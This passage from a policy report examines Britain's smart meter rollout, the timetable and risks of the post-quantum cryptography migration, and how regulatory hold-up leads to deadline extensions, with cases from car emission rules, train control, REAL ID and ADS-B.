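In 2016, the department estimated that the program would cost £11.0 billion, or £374 for each home with both gas and electricity. The 2018 audit found at least £0.5 billion in extra costs. The department's 2019 estimate was £13.5 billion, partly because it covered the years to 2034 instead of 2030. All figures are in 2011 prices.

The cost of a home visit also rose. In 2021, suppliers spent an average of £256 for one of their own installers to fit a gas and an electricity meter, compared with the £173 the department had assumed. The 2023 audit attributed the increase to the pandemic, a shortage of installers and repeat visits to fix technical problems. The department collected suppliers' costs every year but had not added them up to show the program's total cost so far.

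In 2022, the government gave each supplier a binding yearly target. Only one of the 13 large suppliers met its targets for both gas and electricity that year. Together, the 13 installed 3.7 million meters against a target of nearly 5 million.

The suppliers blamed reluctant customers and a shortage of installers. They said they had already reached most of the households that wanted a smart meter, and in a November 2022 survey 41% of people without one had concerns about them. Large suppliers had fewer than 6,000 installers in September 2022, over 1,000 fewer than in March 2020. Companies that trained new installers often lost them to competitors.

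DESNZ and Ofgem thought suppliers could do better. In the same survey, 37% of people without a smart meter said they would seek or accept one within six months. If they had all received one, the national share would have risen by roughly 16 points in half a year, but it rose by about two points in the next quarter. Either suppliers were failing to serve willing customers, as the department believed, or many people who say yes in a survey do not book an appointment. The 2018 audit supports the second explanation, since most suppliers had found that even customers who wanted a smart meter treated it as a low priority. But the large suppliers achieved between 48% and 110% of their electricity targets, which suggests that management mattered too.

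Suppliers paid £10.8 million for missing their 2022 targets, according to POST. That is about £9 for each meter the large suppliers were short of their targets. Installing the meters would have cost a supplier far more, so the payments alone gave it little reason to catch up.

Some apparent refusals are due to practical obstacles. Private tenants may not know they can ask for a smart meter, and in large blocks of flats the meter can be too far from the display to connect. In March 2023, 43% of electricity meters in London were smart, compared with 62% in the East Midlands.

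Refusing a smart meter may also get harder. Manufacturers have largely stopped making traditional meters for the British market, although suppliers can refurbish old ones. For small and medium-sized businesses, the government is introducing contracts that depend on having a smart meter, according to its *Non-domestic smart meter rollout post-2025*.

### What the auditors could check for themselves

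The auditors had access to papers that outside researchers could not see, including the department's 2013 business case, its risk register and its submissions to ministers. In 2018, they found that the submissions had not acknowledged until March of that year how hard it would be to connect first-generation meters to the platform. They also ran the department's cost model with different assumptions and found that the net benefit depended most on how much energy households saved.

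The 2023 audit relied on a DESNZ-commissioned study for its evidence on energy savings. The study found that homes with smart meters used about 3% less energy, but it covered only four suppliers, one of which provided most of the homes. The homes got their meters between 2015 and 2018, and people who accept a meter early may be more interested in saving energy than people who accept one later.

The auditors got their counts of installed and working meters from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which collects them from suppliers. The department's regional figures covered only electricity and did not show how many meters were working, so the auditors could not tell where faults were most common. They also held a focus group with four suppliers that the industry's trade body had chosen.

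A later survey raises doubts about the official count of working meters. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, found that 36% of people with smart meters, or 6.7 million households, regularly have to send in readings themselves. DESNZ counts only 3.1 million smart meters in traditional mode. Even if each were in a different home, they would account for less than half of those households. Some meters may fail too briefly to appear in the official figures, and some people may send readings that their supplier does not need.

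A parliamentary committee reviewed the program after the 2023 audit and concluded that the rollout was too slow. It said that about half of the 3 million faulty meters had temporary problems that suppliers could resolve.

### Communications hubs on 2G and 3G

Each home with a smart meter has a communications hub, a small unit that links the meters to the central platform. In the north of Great Britain the hubs use long-range radio. In the central and southern regions, most use the 2G and 3G mobile networks of Virgin Media O2, which is already closing 3G. The company will start closing 2G in summer 2029, according to Jackson (2026) in *O2 UK Set to Start 2G Mobile Network Switch Off in Summer*. Once the last British 2G network closes, by the end of 2033, any hub that still relies on 2G or 3G will lose its connection, and its meters will no longer send readings automatically.

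In 2018, the National Audit Office warned that 2G networks might close before 2030. Suppliers began installing 4G hubs only in December 2024. The department had assumed that hubs would last 15 years, but a 2G hub installed in 2024 will be at most nine years old when the last 2G network closes.

By 2033, suppliers must take all reasonable steps to replace the old hubs and any first-generation meters that would stop communicating. POST reports that 7 million smart meters could lose their connection. TechRadar's *Millions of UK smart meters will need replacing* puts the number at 12 to 13 million and the cost at about £4 billion. ServerNews' *С отключением 2G-сетей в Великобритании придётся заменить до 13 миллионов умных счётчиков* (2026) attributes that estimate to Wirepas, which sells communications technology. One hub usually serves two meters, so the two numbers may differ partly because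 they were counted differently. The cost works out at about £320 a meter, which seems high for a home that needs only a new hub.

From April to June 2026, large suppliers replaced 564,000 smart meters in homes and made 503,000 new installations. Replacements rose from 14% of the total in early 2022 to 53% in this quarter, while the total stayed at about a million a quarter.

About 15 million traditional meters remain in homes. At the current pace, suppliers would need until late 2033 to replace them. To finish by the end of 2030, they would have to install about 830,000 new meters a quarter, two-thirds more than now, and persuade people who have so far refused one.

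Proof-checking hardware could face a similar problem if inspectors monitored it remotely. Someone would have to visit each laboratory to replace the connection if it didn't last as long as the synthesizer.

### Italy, Sweden and Germany

A 2009 European Union law called for smart electricity meters for 80% of consumers by 2020, but a country could opt out if its own analysis found that the costs exceeded the benefits. By 2024, 15 of the 27 member states had passed 80%, according to POST, but this figure does not show how many met the 2020 deadline.

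| Country | Households with a smart meter (2024) | Who installs |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100% | Network operators |
| Sweden | 100% | Network operators |
| Finland | 99% | Network operators |
| Netherlands | 90% | Network operators |
| Ireland | 84% | Network operators |
| Great Britain | 75% (electricity, June 2026) | Suppliers |
| Poland | 36% | Network operators |
| Romania | 27% | Network operators |
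| Germany | 2% | Network and meter operators |

Sweden's smart meter rollout started in 2003 and took seven years, and Finland's took five. In Italy, each network operator's rollout took about five years. Italian households could at first refuse a meter, but the government later made meters compulsory.

Germany's figure is low mostly because its government required smart meters only in homes that used at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, having concluded that they were not worth the cost in other homes. Portugal had decided by 2014 against a rollout but later reversed that decision, and ten years later 99% of its households had a smart meter.

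In most countries, the network operator owns the electricity meters as well as the local cables. It can install meters house by house along a street, and it still owns the meter when a customer changes supplier. In Britain, suppliers are responsible for installing the meters. Their customers are scattered across the same streets, and they compete for the same installers. In 2009, the department considered giving the job to network operators but decided that changing the rules for the meter market would take too long. It also thought that suppliers had a closer relationship with customers.

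Giving the job to suppliers rather than network operators seems to have slowed Great Britain's rollout, although rollouts run by network operators have also been slow in Poland and Romania. Great Britain also let households refuse, included gas meters and required suppliers to offer displays, all of which made the task harder. But the Netherlands also let households refuse and included gas, Ireland chose to include gas meters and make displays compulsory, and both countries have a larger share of homes with smart meters than Great Britain. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two countries, neither of which had all three complications.

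## Plans and forecasts for post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers designed post-quantum cryptography to replace the internet's public-key encryption and withstand quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. This transition is at an earlier stage than Britain's smart meter programme, in which suppliers had installed millions of meters by the time auditors examined them. Most of the evidence therefore consists of deadlines, forecasts and an audit of preparations.

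### How a quantum computer would break today's encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on one, even if someone is listening. This is called key establishment. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show who sent a message or published a software update. An RSA public key, one of the most common kinds, contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key.

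In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the powers of 7. When they are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has a length of 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the cycle, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly. A version of the method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind of public-key cryptography.

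No quantum computer is yet large enough to break current public-key encryption. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years. But an adversary can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when such a computer exists, and upgrading the encryption later will not protect traffic that has already been copied.

Once two computers have agreed on a secret, they encrypt the rest of their communication with a symmetric cipher, which quantum computers threaten much less. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptography standards, will keep approving symmetric methods of at least 128-bit strength, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official. The migration therefore mainly concerns key establishment and signatures.

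### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organization has started early enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The data are safe only if

x + y ≤ z

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hospital starts replacing the encryption it uses to send patient records, which must stay secret for 10 years.

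| Migration ends | Quantum computer arrives | x + y | z | Records at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | End of 2041 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 15 | Those sent from 2032 to 2035 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2041 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 15 | None |
| End of 2030 | End of 2036 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | Those sent from 2027 to 2030 |

If the records had to stay secret for 25 years, the hospital would fail the test even if it migrated instantly and a quantum computer were 20 years away. The records would be exposed only if somebody had copied the traffic, but the hospital would probably never know whether anyone had.

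For most signatures, x is zero, because nobody can forge one until the quantum computer exists. That probably explains why American deadlines give agencies an extra year for signatures. Devices that rely on the same signing key for their whole lives are an exception, because a forger could send one a false software update many years after it was sold.

An organization usually knows x, but it can only estimate y until it has found all its vulnerable equipment, and nobody knows z. GAO's chart of predictions from 32 quantum experts dates from December 2024. The inequality is most useful when it gives the same answer across the whole range of forecasts, as it does for the 25-year records.

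### The deadlines have moved earlier

In 2022, a national security memorandum set 2035 as the target for migrating federal systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. On June 22, 2026, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* set earlier dates for priority systems. The Federal Register lists the order as 14412, although some news reports called it 14409.

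The priority systems are "high value assets" and those whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Agencies have some flexibility in deciding what counts as a high value asset, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. An agency could therefore make its deadline easier to meet by designating fewer systems.

The table also includes a Defense Department strategy described in Skadden's *New executive orders and government strategy* (2026). Australia's date comes from GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, and the European Union's comes from a roadmap its member states agreed on in 2025.

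| Who must act | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | From January 1, 2027 |
| US priority civilian systems | Post-quantum key establishment | December 31, 2030 |
| US priority civilian systems | Post-quantum signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Certain federal contractors | Meet NIST standards, including post-quantum ones (rule not yet final) | December 31, 2030 |
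| US Defense Department | Every system supports post-quantum cryptography or leaves service | December 31, 2030 |
| US Defense Department | Every system uses it | December 31, 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Organizations finish their highest-priority work | January 1, 2031 |
| European Union | Member states protect high-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| Australia | Complete transition | 2030 |

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. But the order's text is narrower, and the guidance OMB published two days later has phases running to 2035.

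NIST's 2024 draft plan would have deprecated the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 (agencies could still use them but should be moving away from them) and banned them after 2035. NIST approved the final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on October 21, 2026. Six weeks later, NIST announced that a more aggressive timeline would follow soon, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

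On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems, such as those that hold classified information, to speed up their migration immediately because of discoveries by AI companies. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that the companies had disclosed the discoveries, which affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat.

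Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. If so, z may be close to zero for those curves, and forecasts about quantum computers can't be used to estimate how much time is left.

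Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Google's target is 2029. These companies control most of their software, so they can probably move faster than a government department with equipment from hundreds of suppliers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action but kept its 2031 date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*.

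None of the conversion deadlines has arrived yet. The first real test is the NSA's purchasing rule, and it applies only to new equipment.

### GAO's audit of 24 agencies

GAO's October 2026 audit is the best evidence of how ready federal agencies were. The auditors used OMB guidance to choose three practices agencies should follow to prepare for the migration. They examined cryptography inventories, funding assessments and other planning documents at 24 large agencies. No agency had fully carried out the three practices.

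GAO attributed this partly to a shortage of staff who understood cryptography. Agencies also lacked procedures for listing their vulnerable systems and estimating replacement costs, and they lacked plans for testing the new algorithms. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agreed, two partly agreed, seven took no position, and one disagreed with three of its four.

GAO issued the original, sensitive version of the audit in September 2025 and spent a year preparing a public version with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The findings therefore predate the executive order, and some agencies may have improved since. However, an agency without a reliable inventory in 2025 had little more than five years to find and convert its priority systems by the end of 2030.

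Inventories also caused trouble during the year 2000 repairs and the federal move to IPv6. Cryptography is harder to list than computers because it can be embedded in products an agency has bought. The executive order requires the Department of Homeland Security to publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", which would let software assess the cryptography in a product. The guidance is due in March 2027, five months after the deadline for agencies' migration plans.

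### Browsers moved quickly, but certificates and equipment did not

In August 2024, NIST published ML-KEM, its main post-quantum standard for key establishment. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, already support it. The messaging services Signal and iMessage also support it. Cloudflare found that by late October 2025, more than half of the human-initiated web traffic on its network used post-quantum key establishment.

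Most of those people did nothing themselves. A few companies updated their browsers and servers, and a connection used the new method whenever both ends supported it. That share does not include signatures, so an attacker who could forge a website's signature might still impersonate the site.

Signatures have moved more slowly. Ryan reports that software libraries are only beginning to support ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard, and that some systems use it to sign software and certificates. A website's certificate links the site's name to its public key, and a browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts the organization that signed it, so certificate issuers, browsers and websites all have to change.

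The new signatures are also much larger. A common size for an RSA signature is 384 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. A laptop can easily handle the difference, but a small sensor may not have enough memory or enough room in its message format.

Equipment that nobody can update is the slowest to transition. In its December guidance, the NSA told organizations to triage such equipment, Otto reports. The agency also warned that buying products without quantum-resistant protection could lead to expensive hardware replacement, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). For systems that cannot yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. An industrial controller bought today might last 15 years, well past every date in the table.

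### How long earlier replacements took

The replacement of SHA-1 shows how long the slowest parts of a transition can take. SHA-1 condenses a file into a short fingerprint, which the file's author then signs. In 2005, researchers showed that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take much less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. NIST told agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2013. The major browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates only in 2017, the year researchers produced the first public pair of different files with the same fingerprint. In 2022, NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for ending the remaining federal uses.

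The web took about 12 years to abandon SHA-1, and federal agencies will have had 25 years to do so. Replacing DES, a symmetric cipher from the 1970s, was similarly slow. NIST approved its successor, AES, in 2001, but allowed agencies to encrypt new data with Triple DES, a strengthened version of DES, until the end of 2023.

Agencies have a little over six years from the publication of ML-KEM to the 2030 deadline, about half the time the web needed to replace SHA-1. Automatic updates are more common now, and a few large cloud companies run many more of the world's systems, so the easier parts of the transition should go faster. But post-quantum signatures often don't fit into existing systems as easily as SHA-1's replacements did. The 2030 date looks plausible for web connections and optimistic for certificates and equipment. The 2035 date is closer to the historical pace, though some old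 devices might still be in use even then.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is very hard in so many dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys small and the calculations fast.

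On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as n, the size of each structured component, increases. Suppose two attacks both take 2^100 steps when n is 1,024. If the first is exponential, doubling n doubles the exponent, so the attack takes 2^200 steps. If the second takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps, doubling n raises the total only to 2^121. These formulas are simplified, but they show why a designer could no longer count on larger components to add much security.

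The two standards add more components for extra security and keep the size of each, n, at 256, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) points out. The group, made up of outside experts, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from practical.

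That is strong evidence that the published algorithm threatens nobody today, but it doesn't show what a better algorithm could do. The review group expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Some of its members first saw the papers only two weeks before it published its assessment. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind both standards over the long run. Its other papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic pattern and are less efficient.

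### Changing the target partway through

Doubts about a new standard give owners a reason to postpone buying it. The review group advised against waiting, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack on lattices would need. The NCSC also told organizations to keep to their existing schedules (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Two days later, the US agencies disclosed the separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which strengthened the case against waiting.

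Moving too fast is also risky. Before the government's announcement, Ryan warned organizations already using the new algorithms that a mistake made while rushing to replace them was a greater danger than the lattice attack. Soghoian fears a hurried worldwide upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. Both warnings are reasonable, but they are better arguments for upgrading the most important systems first than for delaying all of them.

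A hybrid can limit the damage from a bad choice by combining an old method with a new one. Two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two to make the final key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. However, the most common hybrid on the web uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda's inference is right, that half offers much less protection than its designers expected, and the connection depends mostly on ML-KEM. The review group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and wants NIST to standardize more alternatives, even less efficient ones.

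Alternatives take time to develop. NIST asked for post-quantum candidates in 2016 and published its first standards eight years later. In 2025, it chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for the lattice-based ML-KEM. It already has a non-lattice signature standard, SLH-DSA, and is still evaluating other signature schemes, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Owners can prepare for another change by buying systems whose cryptography can be replaced, which is called cryptographic agility. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends making this part of the migration. The device needs a secure way to receive new algorithms, spare memory and processing power, and message formats with room for larger keys. These add to the price, but without them the owner might have to replace the device if an algorithm fails. Supporting several algorithms also creates a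 weakness, because an attacker can sometimes trick two devices into using the oldest one they share. Operators therefore have to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones.

Proof-checking hardware would need replaceable cryptography too. In one version of Tegmark and Omohundro's design, a small device checks a trusted server's signature instead of the whole proof. If someone learned to forge that signature, the device would accept dangerous instructions even though its proof rules were sound. Manufacturers could fix this with an update, but the update system would also need a signature that nobody could forge. They would therefore have to install a backup method based on different mathematics before selling the device.

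## Why regulators extend deadlines

The deadlines for post-quantum cryptography have moved earlier, which is unusual. Congress postponed the end of analog television, and the card networks twice extended the deadline for fuel pumps. California gave truck owners extensions, and Lawson, a company that had already paid to comply, sued over them. Some extensions are sensible, but owners who expect one have a reason not to prepare, and if enough of them are unprepared, the regulator may feel forced to grant it.

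### The hold-up argument

*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) considers companies that can comply cheaply with a planned rule only if they first make an investment they cannot undo. By not investing, they can force the regulator to drop the rule. Economists call this a regulatory hold-up. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) had already applied game theory to American car emission rules.

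In a hypothetical industry of ten equal carmakers, each can spend $100 million on cleaner engines before the deadline. If the regulator enforces the deadline, a company that has not invested must stop selling cars for a year and loses $300 million. If the regulator postpones the deadline, that company loses nothing.

Closing one company does the public little harm, because the other nine can build most of the missing cars. Each further closure does more harm than the last. Suppose that closing k companies costs the public $45 million × k², while letting one company sell dirty cars for another year causes $200 million of pollution damage.

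| Unprepared companies | Cost of enforcing | Cost of postponing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 million | $200 million | Enforce |
| 4 | $720 million | $800 million | Enforce |
| 5 | $1,125 million | $1,000 million | Postpone |
| 10 | $4,500 million | $2,000 million | Postpone |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no company can gain by changing its plan alone: all ten companies invest, or all ten wait. If nine invest, the tenth expects the regulator to close it unless it invests too, so it spends $100 million to avoid losing $300 million. If nine wait, the tenth expects a postponement and would spend its $100 million for nothing. The companies are better off if they all wait, but the public would prefer them to invest, since $1 billion of spending would prevent $2 billion of damage.

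Each company decides whether to invest by guessing what the regulator will do, so the companies do not have to conspire. It is worth investing if a company thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three. A regulator that has already extended a deadline will find it harder to convince them that the chance is that high.

### Penalties, staggered dates and permits

If every unprepared company must pay a $120 million penalty even when the regulator extends the deadline, investing is cheaper than waiting, so no company has to guess what the others will do. But the regulator has to collect the money, and ten companies facing the same penalty would all lobby against it.

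*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) assumes that a government cannot penalize a failure to invest, because a court could not verify something like research effort. The government can measure emissions, however, so the paper proposes taxing polluting companies and giving the money to clean ones. If nine of the ten carmakers waited and paid $120 million each, the one that had invested would receive $1.08 billion and have a strong reason to defend the policy. The scheme does not always work, even in theory. In the paper's model of two companies that sell identical goods and compete on price, only one invests.

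Staggered deadlines limit how many companies a regulator might have to close at once. If the ten carmakers face deadlines two at a time, closing both companies in a pair costs $180 million, less than the $400 million of damage from excusing them. The regulator would therefore enforce each deadline, and the companies would know it. Companies with early deadlines might reasonably complain that those with later ones could undercut their prices in the meantime.

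With tradable permits, the regulator could let each company sell 60% of its usual number of dirty cars. If all ten companies waited to invest, the industry would have to cut sales by four companies' worth, a cut the regulator would still be willing to enforce. Each company would lose $120 million in sales, so investing would be cheaper than waiting, even for a company that could not sell its spare permits. After four companies had invested, the rest could buy enough permits to keep selling as many dirty cars as before, so the regulator would need to reduce the supply of permits in later years. In Gersbach and Glazer's own model, permits can lead every company to invest even if no company trades them.

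### American car emission standards

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides from 1976. *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels et al., 2020) recounts that House negotiators wanted to allow unlimited extensions, but Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, refused to let the EPA extend the deadlines by more than one year.

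The EPA turned down the carmakers' first request in May 1972. The table shows what happened next. Its main sources are *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) and, for the final dates, *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007).

| Date | Who acted | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide delayed to 1976 | Fitting catalytic converters to every car at once could disrupt production |
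| July 1973 | EPA | Nitrogen oxides delayed to 1977 | Technology not ready |
| June 1974 | Congress | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide delayed to 1977, nitrogen oxides to 1978 | Fuel shortages |
| March 1975 | EPA | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide delayed to 1978 | Converters might emit harmful amounts of sulfuric acid |
| August 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons delayed to 1980 and carbon monoxide to 1981; nitrogen oxide limit loosened from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile from 1981 | Carmakers could not legally sell their 1978 models |

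Congress tightened the nitrogen oxide limit by 60% from 1994, which brought it back to the original 0.4 grams, 18 years late.

The first extension followed a lawsuit by the carmakers. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973) wrote for the appeals court that the EPA's power to shut down the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one in seven American jobs depended on cars. Muskie had said during the original debate that Congress would act if a shutdown were imminent, so the carmakers had good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce the date.

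An EPA official had argued for refusing the extension and relaxing the standard later if necessary. Leventhal objected that this would punish the best-prepared company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, but the EPA would probably relax the limit to whatever the slowest of the big three could meet. Ford would then have paid for cleaner cars that performed worse than its rivals'.

There was also a real technical problem. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had run the required 50,000 miles. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), the EPA feared parts shortages and assembly defects, so it set limits that would require converters on all new cars in California, about 10% of national sales, and on only some elsewhere. This staggered the deadline by region instead of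 by company.

Not all the carmakers waited, unlike the firms in the bad outcome of the ten-firm example. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 emission limits for several years, but General Motors testified that catalytic converters were ready. It put them on all its 1975 cars, while Ford and Chrysler put them on about three-quarters of theirs. The interim limits kept the carmakers investing even as the final limits were postponed.

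The 1977 extension looks much more like the result of industry pressure on Congress. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), the industry had supported a filibuster that blocked an extension the year before, and then faced a shutdown unless Congress acted before production of the 1978 models began, which it did. Every American carmaker had said it could meet the final 1980 limits in a Senate bill, according to a statement in the 1977 Congressional Record, so the companies were asking for more time rather than claiming the limits were impossible.

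*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares these rules with a 1969 federal plan to require airbags. According to Lee and colleagues, it argues that the EPA was more credible because long delays needed an act of Congress, while the car safety agency could postpone its own airbag rule. Lee and colleagues think this gives too little weight to how hard each technology was to develop. Both explanations are plausible, and two cases are not enough to distinguish between them.

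The emission rules did eventually work. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, finds that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967.

### Positive train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required it on major American rail lines by the end of 2015.

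By 2015, most U.S. railroads said they would miss that year's deadline to install positive train control, which automatically stops trains to prevent certain accidents. They blamed the difficulty of making different railroads' equipment work together, a shortage of suppliers and radio spectrum, and a federal review that had held up thousands of antenna poles. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals rather than operate illegally. Two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018.

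The threat to stop service fits the hold-up model, but the delays also had other causes, including the government's own review of the antennas. The 2015 law also allowed a railroad up to two more years, but only if it had installed its equipment, acquired its spectrum and made enough progress on training and testing. Only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018, and most of the others used this extension, generally because they still had to test their systems or connect them with other railroads'. The system was working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles, by the end of December 2020.

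The delay contributed to three deaths in December 2017, when an Amtrak train derailed in Washington State after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit. The railroad had not yet activated positive train control on that line, and federal investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the derailment.

### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum standards for the state driver's licenses that Americans can use to board domestic flights. States were supposed to comply by May 11, 2008. The Department of Homeland Security did not start enforcing the rule at airports until May 7, 2025.

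| Announced | New date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | End of 2009, or May 2011 for states that had made enough progress | States needed time after the department issued its final standards four months before the deadline |
| December 2009 | Interim deadline suspended | Most states were not ready, and Congress was considering a replacement law |
| March 2011 | January 2013 | Tight state budgets and uncertainty about the replacement law |
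| December 2012 | Phased enforcement, later set to begin in 2014 | Many states still fell short |
| December 2014 | October 2020 for all travelers to have a new card | States had started issuing cards late |
| March 2020 | October 2021 | The pandemic had closed licensing offices |
| April 2021 | May 2023 | Offices were still working at reduced capacity |
| December 2022 | May 2025 | Backlogs from the pandemic |

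The department was largely to blame for the first extension, and few people would dispute the one in March 2020. Between those two extensions, the states had a strong bargaining position. Several legislatures had passed laws against complying, and to enforce the deadline, the department would have had to stop millions of their residents from flying with their usual licenses.

Even in 2025, the government avoided a hard cutoff. Travelers without an acceptable document could usually still fly after extra identity checks, and since February 2026 they have had to pay $45 for those checks. Like the individual penalty in the ten-firm example, the fee penalizes each unprepared traveler without closing an airport.

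### ADS-B Out, a date that held

ADS-B Out is equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position to air traffic controllers and nearby aircraft. In May 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring it in most of the busier controlled airspace from January 1, 2020. The FAA kept that date, as it had repeatedly said it would.

Owners had almost ten years to prepare. The FAA finished the main network of ground stations in 2014, and manufacturers were selling approved equipment well before the deadline. The agency also offered $500 rebates to some owners of small aircraft. Most importantly, the FAA could enforce the deadline by keeping aircraft that had not been upgraded away from busy airports. This harmed almost nobody except their owners, who could still fly in much of the country's other airspace.

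Years before the deadline, the FAA let airlines whose GPS receivers were not accurate enough keep using them until the end of 2024 if they had a plan to upgrade. The FAA kept the general deadline partly because it had already given more time to the owners it was least able to ground.

Roughly 100,000 American aircraft, about half of the active fleet, had the equipment when the rule took effect. That share understates compliance because many of the other aircraft never entered the airspace the rule covered. The FAA had estimated that 100,000 to 160,000 small and private aircraft would need the equipment.

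A rule for AI chips would fall on a few large designers, as the emission rules did on carmakers. Synthesizer laboratories are more like aircraft owners, because an authority could penalize one laboratory without disrupting the others.

### Telling a good reason from a strategic one

An extension is justified if no compliant product exists or if enforcing the deadline would be more dangerous than waiting. A National Academies paper gives the example of California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule, which the state scaled back because carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price.

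Safety is harder to judge in advance. Papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Auto Emissions (1)* show that in 1975 everyone agreed sulfuric acid was harmful, but agencies disagreed about how much converters would release and when it would matter. A senior health official thought the danger outweighed the benefits of converters, while transportation staff thought the opposite. Dexter reports that the feared hazard never appeared, but the EPA could not have known that at the time, so the extension was defensible.

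Whether a company can comply on the day of the deadline is a poor test, because one that deliberately did nothing for five years cannot comply either. Earlier behavior is more revealing:

- Orders, test records and hiring show whether a company tried. In 1972, the EPA complained that carmakers had driven few test cars even 20,000 miles and had seldom repeated their tests. The 2015 rail law made this kind of evidence a condition of further delay.
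- A competitor or supplier may already have a product that works. In March 1964, carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices, three of them from outside suppliers. By August, the carmakers had found that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.
- An owner who really needs more time should use it. Repeated requests with little progress between them are suspicious, unless something new has gone wrong, such as a pandemic.

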